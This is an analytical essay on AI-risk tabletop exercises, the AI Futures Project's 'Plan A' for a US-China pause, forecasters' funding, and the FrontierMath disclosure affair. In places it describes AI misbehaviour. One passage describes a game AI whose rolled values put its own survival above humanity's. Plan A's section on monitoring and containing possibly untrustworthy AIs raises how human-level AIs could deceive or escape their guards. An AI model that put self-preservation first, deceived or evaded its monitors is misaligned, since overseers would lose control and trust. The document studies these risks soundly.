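*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded a national AI company. Criminals were using the company's model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the ministers could no longer solve the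 problem by pressuring one company.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree in advance on what would make an AI incident a national crisis, and to hire people who could evaluate models independently. The first priority has better support than most items in after-action reports because it rests on what serving officials did during the exercise as well as what they said they wanted.

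### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is much closer to a board game. It grew out of free-form role-plays that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began running in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that it had been tested at more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants. A page on the game by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work took place, lists five versions for different audiences and says the designers wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions about AI.

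Three facilitators ran the best-documented version 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports almost 200 hours of play in total, or about four and a half hours a game. Each game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

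Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort. A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as offering visas to AI researchers or blockading Taiwan. The limit of two forces teams to prioritize, as a busy government would have to. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep actions or research secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at the same time and tells the players what happened.

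The facilitator keeps track of each team's budget and its military, cyber and soft power. These scores affect the chance that an action succeeds, and a dice roll often determines the outcome. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Research follows a technology tree, a diagram showing which advances make others possible. The tree has two branches, one for AI that understands language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New products bring "concerns", such as misinformation or unemployment, which somebody has to deal with. At the fourth and highest level, players can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

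A team that deploys such an AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy one in the same turn. Each team rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three.

### What the facilitators remember

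The findings from these 43 games come from the reflections of the three facilitators, who all helped create the game and co-wrote the paper. Each facilitator listed answers to three questions, such as which storylines kept recurring. They then sorted the answers into groups in a session led by a fourth co-author, who had not facilitated any of the games. To refresh their memories, they had forms filled in after 17 games and reports they had written for clients after about a quarter of all the games.

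They remember companies racing each other in almost every game in which research was public. The companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Governments reacted late. When one side was about to win, the other often attacked to stop it. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually broke them. Good endings nearly always required rival governments or companies to cooperate.

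At the final decision, no team in any of the games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered almost every team the choice and many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI safety. This is weak evidence about what real companies would do, because players who have spent four hours waiting to see how the story ends lose nothing by taking the risk. In some games, players did agree to pause earlier, before anyone could build the most advanced systems, and those games often turned out better.

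### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project starts its exercise at the point in *AI 2027* when AI has just automated coding. The participants play governments, companies and the AIs. A session can last six hours or more.

Unlike the other two designs, this one has a person control the AI. This is important because a human player can lie, make deals and change plans when the others become suspicious, while the AI agents in *Robot Insurgency* do only what RAND wrote for them.

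Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dice roll at the start of the game decided his character's values. His AI was not evil, but he was supposed to put its survival ahead of the good of humanity whenever the two conflicted.

That result changed the problem for everyone else at the table. With a different roll, the player could have helped the humans honestly, and the decision to trust the AI would have been wise instead of dangerous. The roll was random, but somebody had decided which values it could produce and how likely each would be.

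Counting the games that end in catastrophe is a poor way to estimate the risk from AI, because the count mostly reflects the odds the designers chose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI gets dangerous values on a roll of 1 to 4 on a six-sided die, and that half the games with a dangerous AI end in catastrophe while none of the others do. A third of all games will then end in catastrophe. If the designers change the rule so that only a 1 or a 2 gives the AI dangerous values, the share falls to a sixth, even if the players are exactly as careful as before.

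The designers have a reasonable case for using dice to set the AI's values. As Adler explains, the team behind *AI 2027* and many AI researchers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Letting the players choose the AI's values would imply that somebody had solved this problem. With dice, the players at least have to deal with either possibility, that it has been solved or that it hasn't.

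Many other results depend on a facilitator's judgment. One player who had also tried a shorter AI wargame was frustrated that in both games the response to a creative strategy depended on a game master's quick rulings. Such rulings are hard to avoid, since a facilitator may have a minute to decide whether Congress would let the President seize a company, a question constitutional lawyers could study for months.

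### When a rule comes back as a finding

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of such a ruling in *Intelligence Rising*. When the US team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator may require additional dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. One of the paper's findings is that complete nationalisation is easier in China than in the West. This may well be true, but the game produced that result because the facilitators already believed it and ruled accordingly.

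Several other findings have a similar history:

| What the designers built in | What the facilitators observed |
|---|---|
| Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | Companies outpace governments in most games |
| The US team faces an election every two turns | Elections often distract the US and disrupt its long-term strategy |
| Teams can keep actions and research secret | Deception is common |
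| Dice decide whether the final AI is safe, usually even under a treaty | Humanity's survival depends on a roll of the dice |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the last of these results unacceptable. This is a fair warning about how the world prepares for AI, but the game would usually end with a dice roll however well the players had prepared.

RAND's exercises have a milder form of the problem. Smith and colleagues report that quick attribution of the cyberattack was a key need, but they had withheld the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond without it. The notetakers were also looking for missing capabilities, so the report was always likely to list some. The players contributed an explanation of why attribution mattered so much, which was that the best response to one attacker could rule out the best response to another.

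The makers of *Intelligence Rising* acknowledge this weakness. They write that the facilitators steer the story, both explicitly and implicitly, and regularly exchanged lessons, so their reflections are not independent. They also note that facilitators differed in how they handled nationalisation and the safety of the final AI. They would like other teams to build their own games about AI and compare the results, since a pattern that appeared under several sets of rules would be less likely to come from any one of them.

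Running a scenario 50 times instead of five under the same rules would help only a little. One unusual group would be less likely to distort the results, but every group would still play under the same assumptions.

### Who chooses to play

Most players of *Intelligence Rising* were recruited by word of mouth, often from among people already interested in the risks of AI, so they were not a random sample of decision-makers. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Groups arranged the other 38 for their own members. Of these, 19 were for university courses, other training courses and student groups, and four were for AI companies. The paper's list has no separate category for governments, although the designers intended the game for decision-makers.

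People who volunteer for a game about catastrophic AI are probably easier to convince that AI could be catastrophic. They may also cooperate more, or take more care over safety, than real rivals would. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the players' own views could explain this.

They also think the players' actions were more realistic because at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Their presence probably did make the discussion of technology more realistic, but a graduate student who understands AI very well may still have little idea of how a President deals with Congress.

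RAND chose its participants more deliberately. It started with current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect. It also invited officials who had shown an interest in AI and people whom other invitees recommended, which reintroduces some of the same bias. Busy, sceptical officials are the least likely to attend, though one of them might have to make the decisions in a real crisis.

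### The missing comparison

None of these exercises had a control group of similar people who didn't play, or who spent the same afternoon reading a scenario. Without one, nobody can tell how much of any change in players' views came from the game and how much came from spending several hours thinking about AI with well-informed people.

A shorter activity might work just as well. The player who complained about quick rulings guessed that a 90-minute game had been about as educational as an AI Futures exercise that lasted more than six hours. This is one person's impression, but a busy official would want to know whether it is right before giving up a working day.

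Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their comments on how the game affects players are impressions that facilitators formed during and immediately after play. They announced a separate study, with Lara Mani as lead author, that would use surveys and interviews to assess the effects more rigorously.

Smith and colleagues propose testing whether the capabilities on RAND's lists would help. They would run *Robot Insurgency* again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or in a version where the government has already protected critical infrastructure. If those players still couldn't agree on a response, identifying the attacker would look less important than the first four groups thought. RAND would need to keep the rest of the scenario the same and use similar groups of players. In the first four runs, it slightly changed the scenario and the options as it went along, and the groups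 were very different.

### Teaching, ideas and prediction

The evidence best supports using exercises as a source of ideas. An exercise only has to raise a question that people can then investigate by other means, so an idea can be useful even if the player who suggested it was unusual and the scenario was far-fetched. For example, engineers can test whether a backup communication system works, and lawyers can find out whether the government has the power to shut down a fleet of robots.

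Exercises quite likely teach people something too, but the evidence is mostly players' accounts and facilitators' impressions. Adler says in his title that the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were surprised by how much players' beliefs could change, and thought that many players left with more humility about planning because rivals so often ruined their plans. However, a vivid game can change minds even if its assumptions are wrong. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, so that players would consider the possibility. Actual progress turned out closer to the game than to their own forecasts, but they could just as easily have taught several hundred people something false.

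There is little reason to rely on exercises to predict behaviour, because players risk neither their careers nor their lives. RAND also tells them not to feel bound by how any real holder of their office would act. Most designers don't claim to predict anything, and Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

Running *Intelligence Rising* made its facilitators much more worried that an AI race could cause a war. They also became more accepting of the idea that China might win, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, partly because the players who represented China tended to take AI safety seriously. But none of the 43 games took place in China, and most of the players came from Europe and the US. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. The games are therefore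 evidence of how mostly Western people interested in AI imagine the Chinese government. Officials who want to know how Beijing would behave would do better to ask people who study it.

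## How scenarios become policy recommendations

Players in RAND's exercises often wished somebody had already written a plan. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year writing one. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on 9 July 2026, recommends that the US and China agree to delay superintelligence, and describes year by year what would happen if they did. Other groups turn forecasts into recommendations without writing a narrative scenario. Sarma and colleagues at RAND sort policies by how much their value depends on when AGI arrives, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement.

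### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project tests a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The author states the proposal, describes a world that adopts it, and keeps asking what happens next. If she gets stuck, or can only continue by having a government act against its own interests, she has probably found a weakness. She then changes the proposal and tries again.

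The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for AGI fail this test. Some turn out to be empty, such as a call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" that doesn't specify which countries vote and on what. Others depend on a bad analogy. Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers, but if AI can do all office work, and soon afterwards all manual work, there will be no jobs to retrain people for. A third group of proposals sets a goal, such as beating China to AGI, without saying what should happen once it is reached. The essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do during the year before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese data centres, sell China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth, but people who want to win the race rarely say which they have in mind.

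The team also asks whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. Someone writing a treaty into a scenario can easily forget that the countries signing it were racing just before and will look for ways out. One reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't reliably follow their countries' interests. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses the question only as a sanity check. A plan may depend on a president behaving irrationally if its author can explain why he would probably be irrational in the way the plan requires.

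Whether a policy looks useful depends on which scenario the author starts from. The team imagines a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause in the world of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be hostile while its Chinese rival is two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on that decision. But someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which the courts still function and liability makes companies more careful. The team accepts this, and for modest policies it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters and then asking how likely that scenario is.

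### The pause that nobody could check

The team gives an example from drafting Plan A. It wanted the US and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. When it wrote the scene, it noticed that neither government could tell whether the other had stopped, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too, so the pause would probably have collapsed.

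The team added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop the missing technology. It called this "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into use. The addition also changed the team's advice about the present, because the research has to begin well before a deal is signed. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the equipment would take one to two years to prepare. A government that wanted the option of a verified deal in 2029 would therefore have to start by 2027 or 2028. An official could fund the work to keep that option open without expecting the rest of the story to happen.

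The example also shows how an author can judge her own plan too generously. She can make almost any proposal succeed by adding a helpful event earlier in the story, but the proposal then depends on each added event happening. The team says a plausible scenario is only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which doesn't entitle the firm to the contract. It also warns that writing out a future in detail can make an author overconfident in it.

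Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, points out that nobody has publicly worked through any rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. He reasonably argues that this makes the rivals' hidden difficulties harder to find. But it also means nobody yet knows whether Plan A is better than the other plans or just more detailed. Larsen would like to see competing scenarios.

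### What the US and China agree to

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, in which companies race towards superintelligence in secret. Without a deal, this race would have fully automated AI research and produced superintelligence in 2030. *Plan A* describes the decision to adopt the plan as a recommendation, and everything that follows from that decision as a prediction. The AI Futures Project chose to have America make only good choices in the story. Other countries behave as the group thinks they really would, which includes trying to cheat.

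In 2029 the US and Chinese governments agree to pause the development of new models, but people can keep using existing ones. Semafor's *View* says the pause lasts a couple of years. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report on the plan. Companies then resume training more capable models, up to a ceiling that the US and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and keep it there until about 2040 while people and very large numbers of AIs work on making superintelligence safe.

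One recommendation is to make AI companies' research public. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Companies would also have to let the public use the advanced models that they now keep for internal testing, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report of a *Washington Post* interview. Kokotajlo expected the companies to dislike this requirement.

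The plan also uses openness to spread power. The authors fear that even if a company makes its AI obedient, a handful of people could control the world's only superintelligences for several months, which might be long enough to take over. If everyone can read the leading company's research, dozens of companies in several countries can catch up, so no single company has superintelligence to itself for months. Other countries receive data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

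The authors also want each side to be able to destroy the other's computing power, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. New data centres would go where the other side could reach them, so a government that broke the agreement to get ahead would probably lose the computers it needed.

### Counting the chips

The US and China don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps:

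1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in the US, China or countries that depend on one of them. Inspectors at the factories check that chips go only to licensed customers.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. The governments trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia.
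3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install equipment that shows what the chips are doing.

The authors estimate that the second step would find 98.5% of existing chips. They then assume the worst case, in which China has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and to gain a decisive advantage.

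The calculation depends mainly on how little computing power the secret project has. In one version, it has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, when the world has about 200 million, so it has 0.25% of the total. If progress were proportional to computing power alone, the project would need 400 years to do what all the world's chips could do in one. It would be much faster than that because it could also use better algorithms, including other people's.

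The plan's rule that all research be public would also give a secret project everything the legal companies discover. To limit this, the plan has the legal companies progress mostly by using more chips and rely less on new algorithms, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips. Members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan, and the team still considers the question quite uncertain. The figure of "more than a decade" is therefore, much like the forecasts, the output of a model with disputed inputs.

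### Why the delay lasts a decade

The secret project is one reason the authors don't recommend waiting 50 years. Another is that agreements between rivals tend to break down. Alexander cites the nuclear treaties between the US and Russia, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely survived two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have too many buildings to search.

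The plan therefore calls for quickly putting millions or billions of AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want them to want. Because these AIs might be untrustworthy, they would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The plan assumes these measures would not hold a superintelligence, so it keeps the ceiling on AI capability at the level of human experts until researchers can show that a more capable system would be safe.

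Around 2040, governments let AI progress to superintelligence if the AIs have been shown to be aligned. They also give aligned AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected politicians and the Chinese leadership continue to make policy. Many people who would welcome the inspections would find this last step alarming, but a government could adopt the first ten years of the plan without promising to take it. The 2040 date isn't fixed, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure.

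### Calculation and assumption

The plan comes with more than a dozen supplements, and a reader could easily conclude that the authors had calculated all of it. In fact the main parts have very different kinds of support:

| Part of the plan | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can find 98.5% of existing chips | An estimate from sales records and the size of data centres |
| A secret project needs more than a decade | A model of AI progress |
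| World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s | An economic model |
| China accepts the deal | An argument about China's interests |
| Guards and monitoring can contain AIs as capable as the best human experts | A judgment about AIs that don't exist yet |
| Researchers solve alignment by about 2040 | Speculation, with an option to wait longer |
| An American president proposes the deal | An assumption |

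Support is strongest for the parts of the scenario about things that can be counted and weakest for the parts that depend on people's decisions. For example, in the middle of the story, governments solve many old problems because voters and politicians have come to trust AI advisers that forecast the effects of policies. Alexander calls this the authors' "excuse" for the sudden political will.

The dates in Plan A are another assumption, and a later forecast casts doubt on them. The story needed a specific timeline, so Plan A has the two governments reach their deal in 2029, a year before AI would have taken over AI research. Four months after the plan came out, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development. If that is right, a deal in 2029 would come too late. Even a verification programme that began in December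 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Plan A does call for something like its proposals to be adopted soon, because it is unclear how much time remains. But a government that wanted to pause in 2027 would have to rely on whatever means of verification it already had.

### Advice that doesn't need a date

Sarma and colleagues' approach is less exposed to this problem because they separate policies worth adopting whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050 from policies that make sense only if it is close.

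An example with invented numbers shows how such sorting can work. Suppose better security at AI companies would cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2030, but would otherwise achieve nothing. It would be worth the cost if the chance of AGI by 2030 were more than 5%. Suppose also that a halt to all large training runs would cost $500 billion and prevent $1 trillion of damage under the same condition. The halt would be worth the cost only if the chance were more than 50%. An official who puts the chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 60% can therefore agree on the security spending even though they disagree about the halt.

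Sarma and colleagues' advice to plan around events instead of dates is most useful for policies like the halt. The government can draft the law now and, when the chosen event happens, decide whether to pass it. This works only if the event leaves enough time to prepare before the danger arrives. If inspectors need two years to prepare and the danger follows the event by six months, the government should have chosen an earlier event or started preparing before the event happened.

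The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, took a similar approach after employees of AI companies called for governments to pace AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that deliberately slowing AI would do more good than harm. They looked for measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. They also ruled out measures that would put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. If slowing down became necessary, they would first specify what level of automation in AI research was likely to be dangerous, and then reward companies that moved staff and chips from the riskiest research to safer work once AI passed that level.

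One of their seven areas is technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. The AI Futures Project reached the same recommendation in a very different way. Because the two groups agree on this despite disagreeing about whether the US should seek a slowdown at all, it is one of the easier items in Plan A for a cautious official to support.

Policies that make sense under every forecast are usually modest, and if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, they may fall far short of what is needed. An official could adopt all 23 recommendations and still not know what to do once AI passed the danger point.

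### A treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to stop work toward superintelligence first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could continue to use today's safe AI applications. As in Plan A, the parties don't trust each other, so much of the proposal is about how to verify compliance.

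The two proposals differ most over what happens after the pause. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous progress until it can continue without the risk of catastrophe, however long that takes. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project would resume development within a few years and go as far as human-level AI, because it wants those AIs to help solve alignment and doubts that an agreement would last long enough for people to solve it without them. Someone who thinks human-level AIs could escape or deceive their guards should prefer the longer halt, while someone who expects governments to lose patience should prefer Plan A because it aims to finish before that happens.

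A halt is also simpler to describe. Under Plan A, the two governments have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling, while under the draft agreement they mostly have to keep refusing to allow more advanced AI. But everyone would go without the benefits of that AI for as long as the halt lasted, and the US would have to stop while it was ahead.

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a legal text, while the AI Futures Project wrote a story. Diplomats can negotiate the wording of a treaty article, but not a scene in a story. However, a treaty text doesn't describe what happens when one side finds 10,000 unregistered chips on the other's territory and has to decide whether the missing registration is a clerical error.

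### Would either government sign?

Semafor said Plan A read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which the world's leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed. Plan A deals at length with whether China could cheat, but the more serious problem may be that the US government is most likely to reject the very terms most likely to attract the Chinese government.

The authors think China would accept the deal partly because it shares American worries about AI and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, a tie would worsen the US position. Publishing American research and raising the ceiling for both countries together would each reduce the American lead. If the deal instead let the US stay ahead, China would have much less reason to sign.

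Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 points to a country, a tie is worth 50, and losing is worth 0. If the US has a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 70 points on average to the US and 30 to China, so only China prefers a tie.

The authors would say that this leaves out the most important outcome, in which both countries lose control of the AI. If that outcome is worth zero to both countries, the US should prefer the tie once it puts the risk above about 29%. If it is worth minus 100, because it would kill everyone, a risk of 12% is enough. The authors put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–30%, according to ITmedia, and in the second version the deal is better for the US across most of that range. A president who thinks the risk is 2% would do better to race in either version. So Washington would reject the concessions only while it believes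 it could win safely, and the plan depends on someone persuading it that it couldn't.

The AI Futures Project doesn't predict this will happen. In the story, a series of frightening advances convinces the US government that it is losing control, and a wise president makes the offer. A reader of the project's launch post complained that this assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's whole way of thinking by 2028. He thought most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. He also asked why a frightened government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, since the public dislikes them and a takeover is easier to explain in a campaign than a treaty with Beijing.

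*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see what every chip is doing but not how they would make decisions together. If American scientists thought the ceiling could safely rise and Chinese scientists disagreed, even two willing governments would need a rule for deciding what to do. The plan therefore falls short of its authors' own standard, since scenario scrutiny is meant to work out what would happen next.

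In response to the political objection, Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. According to tportal, he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then. Alexander makes the same argument, citing the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the people with a plausible plan ready get to shape it.

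This is a reasonable defence of publishing an unpopular plan, because a president in a crisis tends to choose among options already prepared. But she might choose something faster instead, such as seizing the companies or ordering them to win the race. The verification equipment also takes one to two years to develop, which is too long to wait for a crisis before starting. Kokotajlo's hope therefore depends on governments doing some of the preparation beforehand, which makes it closer to Sarma and colleagues' approach than it first appears.

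The team hasn't tried very hard to make the plan attractive. On its blog, it ranked being correct first, explaining its ideas clearly to a wide audience second, and reaching particular powerful groups "maybe third". Kokotajlo told Semafor that the plan's clumsy framing would probably annoy many people, and that he hoped savvier people would turn it into something more compelling.

### The cost of waiting

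Other critics want faster progress and object to the plan's ten-year delay. They argue, roughly, that if AI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, the delay would leave people poorer and lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". In their scenario, only superintelligence is delayed until 2040. AIs as capable as the best human experts arrive in the first half of the 2030s. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85% of all work and the economy is growing by about 100% a year. A reader of the launch post quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the decade, an average of about 70% a year. The US government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, much faster than the economy grows, because the government ties it to the amount of computing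 power. Alexander argues that people who hope for growth of 10% a year and a cure for cancer by 2050 would get more than that, and sooner.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a slowdown means stagnation, but it is less convincing to someone who accepts the economic model behind the plan. According to the same footnote, output would grow even more without the limits on AI and robots. The plan gives up some growth to lower the risk of catastrophe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, as does the president's decision whether to offer China a tie.

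The reply also depends on human-level AI being as productive as the model predicts. If robots are hard to build, or hospitals and courts take decades to reorganise, growth might stay close to its usual rate and the limits would still apply. Alexander accepts that if AI is only going to bring a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything", but adds that the plan would then hardly matter. That understates the plan's effects, because the world would still have paused its AI companies, moved millions of chips and let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

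## Who pays and how independent the forecasters are

A government should ask who paid for a forecast before relying on it to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Much of the forecasters' money comes from the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies whose progress the forecasters are trying to predict.

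### The donors

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It is Epoch AI's largest donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and the stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of this, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also earns money from clients but doesn't publish how much, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on Coefficient Giving.

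In September 2025 the AI Futures Project reported a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, whom it did not name. About two-thirds of that money therefore came from people whose interests outsiders can't check.

Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Twelve evaluators estimated how useful more money would be to each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a total of $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project, including a $95,000 advance and a pledge to match up to $500,000 in other donations.

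METR has a wider range of donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its earlier policy, which its head, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, was to accept gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

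According to Sarma and colleagues, RAND paid for its review of AGI forecasting with operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Some of those donors also support the groups it reviews. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes funding that METR and RAND shared, and Tallinn's 2025 funding round included $1.022 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

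### Work for AI companies

Epoch AI has done paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, mostly building benchmarks or testing models. It also sells advice to investors. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers answers within 24 hours to clients on a retainer, and lists the venture capital firm Sequoia and a research arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater among its current and former clients.

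Before it takes on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also aims to charge at least as much as a commercial consultant would, so that donors don't subsidise companies. These rules are sensible, but no contract can prevent a company from refusing to hire Epoch AI again because it dislikes a result.

AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for its research. METR doesn't publish what that use would have cost. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR also needs the companies' permission to see their internal evidence, and it competes with them for staff, which Barnes said makes fundraising more important as the companies' salaries rise.

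### The FrontierMath affair

The clearest failure of independence among these groups concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and had access to their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold.

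When Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on the benchmark. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the answers.

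OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath came out in January 2025, after a contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contributing mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email, to keep them from leaking to AI companies. OpenAI already had the problems. Six contributors told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they had not known about OpenAI's access and would have reconsidered taking part, according to AiNews.

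Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that some AI company was paying, and that it had told only a few of them.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several contributors and readers found this inadequate, partly because a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI tried 20 versions of a model on 300 problems, and that every version had a 25% chance of solving each one. The best of the 20 would typically score nearly 30% by luck alone. OpenAI could pick that version and announce its score in good faith, but the version would score only about 25% if Epoch AI then tested it on problems OpenAI had never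 used.

The hidden solutions would have allowed a check of this kind, but Epoch AI was still preparing that set when o3 came out. Its lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it finished its own test. But Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The documented wrong is that Epoch AI misled its contributors and the public about who had them.

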